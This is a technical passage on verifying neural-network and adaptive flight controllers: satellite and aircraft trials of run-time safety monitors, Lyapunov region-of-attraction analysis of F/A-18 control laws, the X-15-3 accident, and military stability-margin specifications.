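After the first test, Djebko and colleagues trained the network further to stay within the new limits. They also penalised jerky commands by subtracting 50 times the squared change in command from one second to the next. Commands are scaled from −1 to 1, so switching a wheel from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other loses 200 points. Holding the satellite perfectly still on target gains only 21 points per step, so the penalty strongly discouraged such swings. But a penalty applies only during training and does not limit what the network can command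 in orbit. There, its commands were still more aggressive than those of the satellite's ordinary controller.

In December the new network performed two sets of scheduled manoeuvres, one of seven and one of six, and settled within 1° every time. Six manoeuvres in the set of seven were the same 120° turn, which took 69 seconds on average in orbit and 37 in simulation. The ordinary controller attempted the same two sets and settled within 1° in only five of the 13.

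The ordinary controller is the one with a simple stability proof. For a turn about a single axis through an angle θ, with moment of inertia I and positive gains k and d, the motion obeys

Iθ̈ = −k sin(θ/2) − d(1 + sin²(θ/2))θ̇.

The function V = ½Iθ̇² + 2k(1 − cos(θ/2)) changes at the rate −d(1 + sin²(θ/2))θ̇², which is never positive. LaSalle's principle then implies that the satellite converges to its target from any initial state with V < 2k, provided the wheels deliver the commanded torque.

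The paper's figures suggest that the controller fell short in orbit because the wheels could not deliver the small torques it commanded near the target. The smallest torque they can deliver is about 0.000015 newton-metres. The gain k on the long axis, Z, is only about 0.0008, so the controller commands less torque than that when the satellite is at rest within about 2° of its target. It should therefore stall at errors of up to about 2° on Z, and it did. The team had to relax the threshold to 1.8° for one set of manoeuvres and 2° for the other before all of them counted as settled. The same effect occurred in the rounded loop, where a small error produced no correction.

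The comparison shows that a controller proven to converge in an idealised model can still have a persistent error on real hardware. It does not show that learned controllers are better than conventional ones, because the satellite's original mission needed pointing only to within 17° and nobody had tuned the conventional controller to do better.

Djebko and colleagues offer no stability proof for the network and leave formal verification to future work. Such a proof would be difficult because the attitude, rotation rates and wheel speeds make up at least nine state variables, and the verifiers described earlier struggled with six.

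### The Safety Cage

A separate program called the Safety Cage, based on a design in the European space agencies' machine-learning handbook, ran alongside the network. In the later tests it capped wheel speed at 1,500 rpm on the X and Y axes and 700 rpm on Z, and wheel acceleration at 100 rpm per second. It also monitored the satellite's rotation, which had a limit of 20° per second on each axis. If the satellite broke a limit, the program would disable the network, stop sending commands and later switch off the wheels. Experiments could last at most 15 minutes.

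The cap on wheel speed limits how fast the satellite can rotate, because the wheels can exchange angular momentum with the rest of the satellite but can't change the total. If the total is zero, then on each axis the satellite's moment of inertia times its rotation rate equals the wheel's moment of inertia times its speed, in the opposite direction. At 1,500 rpm, or 157 radians per second, a wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.0000568 kg·m² carries 0.0089 kg·m²/s of angular momentum. Dividing by the satellite's moment of inertia about the X axis, 0.0428 kg·m², gives a rotation rate of 0.208 radians per second, or about 12° per second.

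| Axis | Satellite's moment of inertia (kg·m²) | Wheel cap (rpm) | Fastest possible rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 1,500 | 11.9° per second |
| Y | 0.0422 | 1,500 | 12.1° per second |
| Z | 0.00985 | 700 | 24.2° per second |

This calculation does not depend on the network, so the bound holds whether the network is well trained, corrupted, or outputting random numbers. The states with zero total momentum and wheel speeds within the caps form an invariant set, so the proof of safety does not require convergence.

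On the Z axis, the 700 rpm cap is too high to keep the satellite under 20° per second. A 578 rpm cap would have done so, as the 500 rpm cap did in the first manoeuvre. With the 700 rpm cap, the satellite depends on the shutdown, which takes effect only after the satellite has exceeded the limit. The rotation slows later, when the wheels are switched off and return their momentum to the satellite.

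The bound also fails if the satellite starts with some angular momentum. The total angular momentum keeps its direction in space while the satellite turns, so momentum that was about the X axis can end up about the Z axis, where the satellite is over four times easier to turn. A rotation of 5° per second about X, within the training range, could become nearly 22° per second about Z even with the wheels at rest.

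Outside forces add momentum too. The available coils could cancel only about three quarters of the satellite's magnetism on the X axis. If the Earth's field, assumed to be 40 microtesla, stayed in the worst direction for 15 minutes, the remaining magnetism could add about 23° per second of rotation around Z, so the protection depends partly on the time limit.

The shutdown itself carries some risk, as Djebko and colleagues recognise. If the Z wheel has reached 700 rpm by countering disturbances while the satellite holds still, switching the wheel off transfers its momentum to the satellite, which then turns at about 24° per second. InnoCube can tolerate tumbling because its solar panels cover every long side, though fast rotation can strain its antennas. The Cage doesn't limit where the satellite points, so a network could aim it in the wrong direction for 15 minutes without violating any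 of the Cage's limits.

No experiment triggered the Cage, so the trials are not evidence that the shutdown works.

### Run-time assurance

The Safety Cage is a simple case of run-time assurance, a method for operating an untrusted controller safely. The standard version, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), has a monitor, a trusted backup controller and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula. The monitor predicts the next state under the untrusted command. The machine receives that command if the predicted state is in a chosen set R, and the backup's command otherwise.

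To prove safety, engineers must show that R lies inside the safe set and that the backup never lets the machine leave R. They must also show that the monitor's predictions are right, so that any command it passes leaves the machine in R at the next check and inside the safe set in between. Then a machine that is in R now will be in R at every later check, whichever controller acts. The untrusted controller can be a network with millions of weights, because the proof doesn't depend on it.

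R must be chosen carefully because a machine can become unrecoverable before it breaks any limit. Suppose the machine in the clipped loop must keep |x| below 2 and the backup is its usual controller, which can recover only from |x| < 1. A monitor that waited until x = 1.5 would switch too late. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds without predicting, and the network might push outwards at full strength between checks, it has to switch by x = 0.81. Another 0.1 seconds of delay lowers the switching point to 0.64. If there is no extra delay but the drift is 1.25x instead of x, the switching point is 0.61, so a monitor designed for a drift of x would switch too late.

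Some designs simulate the backup controller on board at every step instead of relying on a proved set. They keep the latest simulated path that stays within the limits, so there is always a safe path to fall back on. This requires an accurate simulation and a path that ends somewhere the machine can remain.

Switching can also destabilise a machine that either controller would stabilise alone. Suppose one controller gives x₁⁺ = 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0, and another gives x₁⁺ = 0, x₂⁺ = 2x₁. Each brings every state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, the state can go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling in size at every step. Separate stability proofs for the network and the backup therefore don't rule out instability when the system switches between them. The argument based on R still holds under switching, because a command is allowed through only if it keeps the machine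 in R.

A switch that makes needless corrections also makes a system slower to settle, as Shi, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*. They generate small programs that correct a network's commands. In their quadcopter example, the program computes a trusted command from the tilt and its rate of change, and substitutes it whenever the network's command differs from it by more than 0.59. On eight simulated systems, these programs corrected every unsafe command and intervened less often than those from an earlier method.

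The threshold also needs a proof, because the network can act as a constant disturbance of that size. For example, the clipped loop withstands a constant disturbance of 0.4 but diverges under one of 0.6.

### Limits tested on a fighter aircraft

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a form of run-time assurance on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. The method blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead of switching between them. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180° turn. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. The backup then supplies a share e^(−βh) of the command, where β is a tuning constant, and the pilot supplies the rest, so the backup has full control when h reaches zero.

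*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the untrusted controller in such a system may be a person. Here it was a test pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The team completed 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The aircraft stayed between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace.

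Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. In their model, the aircraft is a point mass in still air and its load follows the command without overshooting, but the real load overshot. A margin in the command limit could remove the excess, but the overshoot shows how a guarantee for the model can fail on the aircraft. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. This broke no limit, though the aircraft would have failed a test that rejects all oscillation.

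Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft. The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) reported some differences from simulation but no major problems after the first such flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in 2026 an AI agent used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. DefenseScoop (2026) shows a crew leaving for one of these missions on 16 April.

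The X-62A flies with test pilots who can disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026), so people serve as both the monitor and the backup, and no theorem covers their reaction time. Judging the agent alone from the 27 intercepts would require knowing how often a pilot stepped in or was about to.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a similar flight test, addresses a gap in the Safety Cage trials. It calls for testing the collision-avoidance and airspace limits with a scripted controller as well as with the network, because a well-behaved network may never get near a limit, while a script can be written to fly toward one.

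### A tokamak and a second satellite

A tokamak tolerates control errors much less than a satellite does, because an elongated plasma is vertically unstable. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network in a simulator built from past experiments and let it control the plasma's vertical position during more than ten discharges. The network kept the plasma stable whenever it was in control. In the seven discharges they analysed, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, similar to that of the machine's conventional controller, and it required less control effort from the coil.

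Here, stable operation is strong evidence that the feedback works near the tested conditions, because the plasma would not have stayed in place without it. It is weak evidence of how the feedback handles disturbances large enough to saturate the power supply, the case Favez studied.

Losses of vertical control are common on this machine. In an earlier series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and vertical movement caused 77 per cent of those, or about 29 per cent of all discharges. At that rate, ten discharges in a row would avoid such a loss only about 3 per cent of the time. This comparison appears to favour the network, but the network controlled only part of each discharge, and the earlier series included different experiments. A run-time monitor for this machine couldn't simply switch the controller off, as the Safety Cage does. It would have to hand over to another working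 controller before the plasma had moved too far.

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report a trial on another small satellite. Their network chose where the satellite should point, and a separate attitude control system turned it. Before the flight, they ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight tests that included a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

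In orbit, the network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30° of a given direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the two requirements conflicted, and the satellite turned away from its target to avoid the Sun. This was the safe choice, though a convergence test would count it as a failure. A separate statistical model that monitored the network's internal signals began predicting the loss of pointing at about 900 seconds, which would leave almost six minutes to switch to a backup.

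### What short, supervised trials can show

Trials like these are a good way to find errors in the model, and one flight may be enough to show that an assumption is false. Djebko and colleagues learned about the 20-second delay in the wheels only by flying them, and the overshoot on the X-62A showed what its simplified equations had left out. Engineers can put such measurements into the model and repeat the proof or the simulation.

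Hardware trials are poor evidence that failures are rare. All 13 manoeuvres in the satellite test succeeded, but even if they were independent, that result is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a failure rate of up to about 21 per cent. The manoeuvres also used a single satellite over a few days in December, with a 15-minute limit, so they could not reveal a slow build-up of momentum over several hours. The test is therefore weak support for the University of Würzburg's claim that it shows AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions".

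Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap": operators won't fly a controller that has had little testing, so it never gets tested enough to earn their trust. Limits enforced at run time can make that testing possible, because their proof does not depend on the controller. With the Z wheel capped at 578 rpm and the starting momentum kept near zero, InnoCube's operators could try any network for a few minutes without risking a dangerous spin. They would still have to test the cap itself, for instance by commanding a wheel to exceed it.

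## Two aircraft control failures analysed afterwards

Engineers designed the controllers of the F/A-18 fighter and the X-15 rocket plane by hand, long before anyone flew a learned controller. The two cases are relevant because both controllers passed the tests of their day and later contributed to crashes, and researchers then applied Lyapunov methods to each. For the F/A-18, the analysis showed a clear difference between two control laws with about equal standard stability margins. For the X-15, researchers designed a controller with a stability proof and reported that it would have prevented the accident, but the proof left out the actuator limit that later investigators blamed. The X-15's original controller also resembled a learned one because it tuned itself and had not been proved stable.

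### The falling leaf

In a falling leaf, an F/A-18 drops while it rolls and swings from side to side, and the pilot can do little to stop it. According to Mitchell (2004), a test pilot's thesis on flight tests of new F/A-18 control software, the motion had destroyed eighteen aircraft since the early 1980s, eight of them since 1999. Mitchell himself entered a falling leaf in 1998 and lost about 14,000 feet before the aircraft recovered.

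Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, describe how the falling leaf motion sustains itself. The motion depends on sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side, which makes the aircraft roll. At a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the tail also stops swinging the nose back into the wind. Rolling and swinging in step then push the nose up harder than the air can push it down, which keeps the angle of attack high. In the slow form of the motion, one cycle takes about seven seconds and sideslip reaches 40° each way.

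Extensive validation of the old control law had failed to detect the problem. In 2001 the US Navy's aviation engineers and Boeing revised the law. The new version estimates the sideslip and its rate of change, and moves the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, in response to both. It suppressed the falling leaf in flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore knew which law was better before they compared the two, and could check which methods of analysis reached the same conclusion.

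### Similar margins for both laws

They began with linearised models of the aircraft in eight different turns. The table gives results for turns with 10° of sideslip. The first four rows are for tests of one control channel at a time, in the turn with the worst margins. The other rows cover errors in all the channels together or in the aircraft model.

| Test | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Aileron gain margin | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB |
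| Rudder gain margin | 21.8 dB | 21.7 dB |
| Rudder phase margin | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Rudder delay margin | 2.00 s | 1.38 s |
| Error tolerated in every command, without leakage between channels | 53% | 55% |
| Error tolerated in every command, with leakage between channels | 33% | 49% |
| Error tolerated in the aerodynamic coefficients | 36% | 50% |
| Worst amplification of a disturbance into sideslip, with coefficients uncertain by 10% | 2.41 | 0.75 |

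Both laws easily met the usual requirement of 6 decibels of gain margin (a doubling of the gain) and 45° of phase margin (a delay of an eighth of a cycle). The first four rows give no sign that the old law was dangerous, and it has the better value in three of them.

The new law did much better when an error in one command could leak into another channel. The earlier loop with transient growth shows how testing one channel at a time can miss the effect of such a leak. That loop is ẋ₁ = 20x₂ + u₁, ẋ₂ = u₂, with the commands u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Multiplying either command by any positive number leaves the loop stable, so each channel has an unlimited gain margin. But if a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second channel with its sign reversed, the second equation becomes ẋ₂ = −x₂ + εx₁. The eigenvalues are then −1 ± √(20ε), so the loop diverges once the leak exceeds 5 per cent.

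A falling leaf couples rolling and yawing strongly, so it makes sense that tests with leakage distinguished between the two laws. But before the flight tests, an engineer would have had to decide which results to believe. In turns without sideslip, the test without leakage favoured the old law, which tolerated errors of 97 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the new one. Linear models also can't reproduce a falling leaf, because the motion depends on nonlinear forces far from steady flight.

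### Measuring the region of attraction

In a companion paper, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (2011), Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas compared the controllers' regions of attraction. For a steady 35° banked turn at 350 feet per second with no sideslip, they calculated how far a gust could push the aircraft from the turn without preventing its return.

The model has seven state variables, six for the aircraft and one stored by the controller. To measure the size of a disturbance, they divided the change in each variable by a typical range, squared the results and added them:

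size = (sideslip/10°)² + (angle of attack/25°)² + (roll rate/35°/s)² + (pitch rate/30°/s)² + (yaw rate/15°/s)² + (bank angle/25°)² + (controller variable/20°)².

A 10° sideslip error with no other disturbance has size 1, and a 20° error has size 4. The states up to any given size form an ellipsoid around the steady turn. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the largest such ellipsoid inside the region of attraction.

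Simulation gives an upper bound on the size of this ellipsoid. If a run that starts at size 2.298 diverges, the largest ellipsoid can't be bigger than 2.298. Successful runs give no lower bound, because a run from an untested starting point between them may still diverge.

A Lyapunov function gives a lower bound on the size of the largest ellipsoid from which every start converges. If the function decreases throughout one of its sublevel sets, and that set contains the whole ellipsoid of size 2.006, then every start in the ellipsoid converges and the lower bound is 2.006.

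To find the upper bound, Chakraborty and colleagues ran simulations from random starting points on the surface of a large ellipsoid. Whenever a run diverged, they shrank the ellipsoid slightly and continued, up to two million runs for each control law. To find the lower bound, they used a sum-of-squares search that alternately improved the Lyapunov function and enlarged the ellipsoid.

| Method | Old law | New law |
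|---|---|---|
| Proof, quadratic function from the linearised loop | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Proof, best quadratic function found | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Proof, best quartic function found | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Nearest divergence found, same model | 2.298 | 5.895 |
| Nearest divergence found, fuller model with actuator limits | 2.154 | 7.132 |

The paper also prints 5.836 for the new law's simulated bound, but the starting state it lists has size 5.895.

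In the model, the largest ellipsoid for the old law therefore has a size between 2.006 and 2.298, and the one for the new law between 4.299 and 5.895. These ranges don't overlap, so the new law has the larger ellipsoid. Establishing this took both methods, because two million runs alone could have missed a failure of the new law at size 2, and the two lower bounds alone could have differed just because the search worked better on one law than on the other.

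With seven variables, an ellipsoid's volume grows as its size to the power 3.5. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the ellipsoid proved for the new law has about 14 times the volume of the one proved for the old law. Given the gaps between the bounds, the true ratio could be from 9 to 44.

The first row of the table shows that a certificate taken straight from the linearised loop covers only a small region. If only the sideslip changes, it guarantees recovery from 0.7° under the old law and 0.9° under the new one. The quartic functions raise these figures to 14° and 21°, but they took between seven and eight hours to compute for each law, instead of a few seconds.

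Simulation alone was also enough to identify the better law. Lai and colleagues raise the risk that Monte Carlo runs miss such effects, which is real when the runs cover only ordinary conditions, but here the runs were used to search for the nearest failure. On a fuller model of the aircraft, which included limits on how far and how fast its control surfaces move, 10,000 runs per law found the old law diverging at size 2.154 and found no divergence closer than 12 for the new law. Enlarging the starting state that had already led to failure in the simpler model then lowered the new law's bound to 7.132.

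### Limits of the F/A-18 model

The sum-of-squares method needs polynomial equations and can handle only about seven to ten state variables. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore held the speed and pitch angle constant, ignored the heading, left out the actuators, and fitted cubic polynomials to the remaining equations. The fit covered changes in angle of attack of up to 25°, but the proved regions extend to about 35° for the old law and 52° for the new one.

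The polynomials were within 10 per cent of the original equations at roughly nine in ten of the points they checked. That is reasonable for engineering, but a proof for the original equations would need a limit on the error at every point. They also simulated the fuller model, including actuator limits, from many starting points in the proved ellipsoids, and every run converged. These tests are useful evidence that the omissions did little harm, but they do not prove it.

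The new law's upper bound is less reliable than the old one's because its starting state seems to have an angle of attack of about 74°, and the flight data behind the model stop at 60°. The units printed next to that state seem to be in the wrong order, because the numbers give the published size only if the second entry, 54.25, is an angle of attack instead of a roll rate. Adding the 20° of the steady turn gives about 74°.

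In the fitted equations, the effect of the tail surfaces on pitch weakens as the angle of attack rises and reverses at about 67°. Feedback that had damped the pitching then amplifies it. The reversal comes from extending a curve beyond its data, so the real aircraft may not fail there. The old law's failure at size 2.154 is more believable, because that run started only about 8° from the steady turn's angle of attack.

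The model is also weak on sideslip. The public data contained no measurements with sideslip, so the model assumes that the effect of sideslip on the sideways force, roll and yaw grows in proportion to the angle. That assumption is doubtful in a falling leaf, which swings through 40° of sideslip each way.

The comparison also covers only one of the eight turns, and it doesn't show that an aircraft leaving the region enters a falling leaf. The simulation that reproduced the falling leaf held the control surfaces still, so neither control law was acting.

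Mitchell describes another mechanism that no version of this model includes. During a departure from controlled flight, the side forces that threw him across the cockpit also moved the control stick, which then sent commands he had not given. Two-seat aircraft have a second stick, which adds to the mass that those forces move. Mitchell suggests this may delay or prevent recovery, and reports that two-seaters had a higher loss rate per flight hour. A proof that assumes the stick is held still would not account for this difference between single-seat and two-seat aircraft.

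It is uncertain whether a Lyapunov analysis would have saved any aircraft. In a draft of the nonlinear paper, Chakraborty and colleagues blamed the original oversight on a lack of suitable analysis tools, reasoning that a simulation could reproduce the falling leaf. In the published version, they dropped this claim and wrote that accurate modelling of the motion is still an open problem and a significant reason why engineers can't predict which aircraft are susceptible. Their model relied on test flights of a later research version of the F/A-18, which the original designers didn't have.

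### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and an altitude of 354,200 feet. Its controller had to work both in dense air, where a small movement of a control surface turned the aircraft sharply, and in air so thin that the surfaces had almost no effect and the pilot steered with small thrusters.

Two of the three aircraft let the pilot select the controller's gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96 that set its own. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describe how it worked:

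1. The controller compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate the pilot had asked for, and multiplied the error by an adjustable gain.
2. A filter picked out the part of the resulting command at frequencies where instability would first appear.
3. If that part was larger than a set threshold, the controller reduced the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain.

Suppose the loop is stable as long as the gain times the effectiveness of the control surfaces stays below 10. If the effectiveness drops from 2 to 0.1 as the aircraft climbs, the highest usable gain rises from 5 to 100. The controller finds this value without measuring the air density. On the way down it has to lower the gain just as quickly, but it does so only after an oscillation has begun. The method keeps the gain as high as possible, so the loop always operates close to instability.

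Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry. It had completed 64 flights before the accident. If those flights were independent and similar, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below about 5 per cent per flight.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15-3 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence, starting one minute after launch:

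- 10:31:07. Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the electrical system. The disturbance continues until 10:33:53.
- 10:31:40. Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre but banks further than planned, and the nose starts to drift slowly to the right.
- 10:32:28. Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers.
- 10:33:05. He switches to direct control of the thrusters with his left hand, apparently without disengaging the MH-96.
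- 10:34:01. He reports a spin.
- 10:34:30. The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive at 45°.
- 10:34:37. The MH-96 goes into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their stops at their top speed of 26° per second.
- 10:34:54. The aircraft begins to break up.

Several failures had combined before the MH-96 controller began to oscillate. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams's responses suggest that he was reading it in the wrong one. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control.

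The oscillation was a known problem. Barshi and colleagues note that the MH-96 tended to go into limit cycles when its gain was at or near the maximum. A run-time monitor could have checked for that condition and switched the controller off, but only 17 seconds passed between the start of the oscillation and the break-up.

### Two explanations

Dydek and colleagues wrote that no recorded flight data were available, so they worked from the radio conversation between the pilot and the ground. They built a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, with an ordinary feedback loop in place of the pilot. To represent the electrical disturbance, they assumed one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll suddenly and permanently lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness.

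The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15°, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that had a stability proof. Under the same fault, the new controller stayed stable and completed the flight. They concluded that with such a controller all 200 or so flights, "without a single exception, would have been performed safely".

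This conclusion goes far beyond the experiment, which tested a single assumed fault in a simulation. The match with the accident is also weaker than it looks, because Dydek and colleagues chose the size, place and timing of the fault. The assumed fault fits NASA's timeline poorly, since the real electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the limit cycle. Their simulated controller oscillated too, but they describe no limit on how fast its surfaces could move, whereas the real surfaces were moving at their top speed.

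NASA re-examined the X-15 accident decades later, partly because engineers wanted adaptive control for new vehicles. An adaptive system planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the loss the only fatal aerospace accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, studied it using reconstructed flight data and an analysis and simulation of the MH-96.

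This work, and a further analysis that Orr and Dennehy published in 2017, led to a different explanation of the limit cycle. The controller's structural filters caused it, not adaptation. The designers had chosen these filters without allowing for the limited speed of the control surfaces.

An aircraft's body bends slightly in flight, and its gyroscopes pick up the vibration. Structural filters keep the controller from responding to this vibration, but they also delay the rest of the signal. Linear analysis can check that the control loop tolerates the delay, provided the control surfaces follow their commands.

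The control surfaces can move at only 26° per second, so they don't always follow their commands. When a command swings back and forth once every two seconds, the frequency that the simulated MH-96 monitored, a surface can follow swings of up to about 8° each way exactly. If the command swings 20° each way, the surface has one second to travel from one extreme to the other, so it moves only 13° each way. It also keeps going until the command, already on its way back, meets it, so it lags by about 49° of the cycle, or 0.27 seconds.

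That is more than a typical phase margin of 45°, and it adds to the filters' delay. The surface also moves less, which weakens the feedback and may offset part of the effect. Still, a loop can damp small oscillations but sustain large ones, so small test commands can miss the problem, as they did in Stein's X-29 simulation.

Under this explanation, the MH-96 still contributed to the accident, because its adaptation method was designed to keep the gain high, which made the oscillation more likely. But a fixed controller with the same gain, filters and actuators could have oscillated in the same way, so a proof that the adaptation was stable would not by itself have prevented the accident.

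### What the 2008 proof covered

The model behind Dydek and colleagues' proof has the form

ẋ = Ax + BΛ sat(δ) + d,

where δ is the command, sat limits its size, Λ reduces the effectiveness of each control, and d is a constant disturbance. The controller doesn't need to know Λ. It learns to compensate by adjusting its gains, and it uses the known size limit to avoid adapting to errors that saturation causes. This model covers the fault they assumed, but leaves out much of what NASA reported.

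| Feature | In the model behind the 2008 proof? |
|---|---|
| Surface that loses effectiveness | Yes |
| Limit on how far a surface moves | Yes |
| Limit on how fast a surface moves | No |
| Structural bending and the filters for it | No |
| Thrusters for steering in thin air | No |
| Wrong instrument readings | No |
| Flight far from the planned path | No |

The last three omissions matter even without the limit cycle. Near the top of the climb, where the heading error grew, the control surfaces had almost no effect and the aircraft relied on its thrusters. The new controller also needs the angle of attack and sideslip, and Adams had switched the source of both to a computer whose malfunction light was on. Finally, the proof linearises the aircraft's motion around the commanded path, so it doesn't apply to an aircraft that is diving upside down.

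The guarantee also covers only whether the system's motions stay bounded, and a bounded motion can still break an aircraft. For the proof, Dydek and colleagues cite *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, which shows that the motions stay bounded if the commands change slowly enough. The X-15-3 broke up under about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and no condition in the proof keeps the loads below those values.

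The clipped loop shows how much it can matter to leave a rate limit out of the model. For ẋ = x + u, with u = −2x limited to ±1, the certificate V = x² guarantees convergence from every start between −1 and 1. Suppose the actuator starts at zero and can change by at most 1 per second. If x starts at 0.9, the actuator takes one second to reach −1. By then x has grown to 1.73, and a command of −1 can no longer bring it back. Only starts within about 0.63 of zero now converge. An actuator ten times as fast would raise this to 0.95. The original certificate is correct only for an actuator that responds instantly.

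Researchers have since added rate limits to such proofs. The 2010 journal version of the X-15 study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, accounts only for limits on the size of a command. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) guarantees stability with a hard limit on the command's rate as well, and notes that an earlier design had allowed the command to exceed its rate limit. Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues (2026) also build rate saturation into their design method in *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles*. Neither result would cover the X-15 accident unless the model also included the structural filters.

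Engineers knew that these effects mattered before the accident. Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the MH-96 partly from NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). Its one-page summary lists actuator rate limiting and structural resonance among the problems that engineers met before the controller flew.

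## What certification rules accept as evidence

The aviation rules and specifications discussed below call for engineers to show that the aircraft tolerates stated errors in its control loops, that certain motions die away, and that any remaining oscillation is small. None calls for a Lyapunov certificate. Several also permit an aircraft to diverge slowly, and no Lyapunov certificate can exist for the steady flight of an aircraft that does.

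### Gain and phase margins

The customary stability margins for flight control come from the U.S. military's *Flight Control Systems* (1975), better known as MIL-F-9490D. The gain margin is the smallest change in a loop's gain that makes the loop unstable. The phase margin is the smallest shift in the signal's timing, measured in degrees of a cycle, that makes the loop unstable.

A gain margin of 6 decibels means the gain can double or halve without making the system unstable, and 8 decibels allows a factor of about 2.5. The delay equivalent to a phase margin depends on the frequency. A phase margin of 45° is an eighth of a second at one cycle per second, but 1.25 seconds at a tenth of a cycle per second.

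| Frequency of the motion | Normal operating speeds | At the aircraft's limit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 cycles per second | 4.5 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| From there up to the first bending vibration of the airframe | 6 dB, 45° | 4.5 dB, 30° |
| Above the first bending vibration | 8 dB, 60° | 6 dB, 45° |

The margins apply in both directions, because an aircraft that is unstable without feedback can go out of control if the gain is too low as well as if it is too high. They are larger at high frequencies, where models of the airframe are less accurate. At 15 per cent above the limit speed, the loop only has to be stable in the model, without any margin.

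The clipped loop, ẋ = x + u with u = −2x limited to ±1, just meets the usual requirement of a 6-decibel gain margin and a 45° phase margin. Near zero, it stays stable until its gain halves, a margin of 6.02 decibels, and no increase in gain makes it unstable. Its phase margin is 60°, equivalent to a delay of 0.6 seconds. These margins measure how wrong the model can be near the equilibrium. Like the eigenvalue, they do not depend on the actuator limit, which sets the size of the region of attraction and therefore how far from equilibrium the machine can start and still return.

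MIL-F-9490D partly allows for this by requiring any analysis to include the major nonlinearities. In practice, engineers check small motions, where slack and friction matter, separately from large ones, where the control surfaces reach their top speed, as in the X-15's limit cycle. The specification also calls for varying one feedback path at a time while holding the others at their normal values. This kind of test failed to distinguish the two F/A-18 control laws.

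The engineers who drafted the specification based the standard margins on earlier aircraft that had given little trouble, not on a theorem. One study they consulted recommended 12 decibels where they settled on 6. The margins have to absorb modelling errors, wear, manufacturing differences, maintenance mistakes and years of small modifications. With approval, a contractor can calculate its own margins from the errors it expects, but they can't be less than half the standard ones.

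Analysis can also miss a feedback loop. When engineers first installed a new steering system in a B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate at 4.2 cycles per second on the ground, and the swings grew until the system disconnected itself. The loop ran through the column and did not involve the air. The engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter and moving a force sensor.

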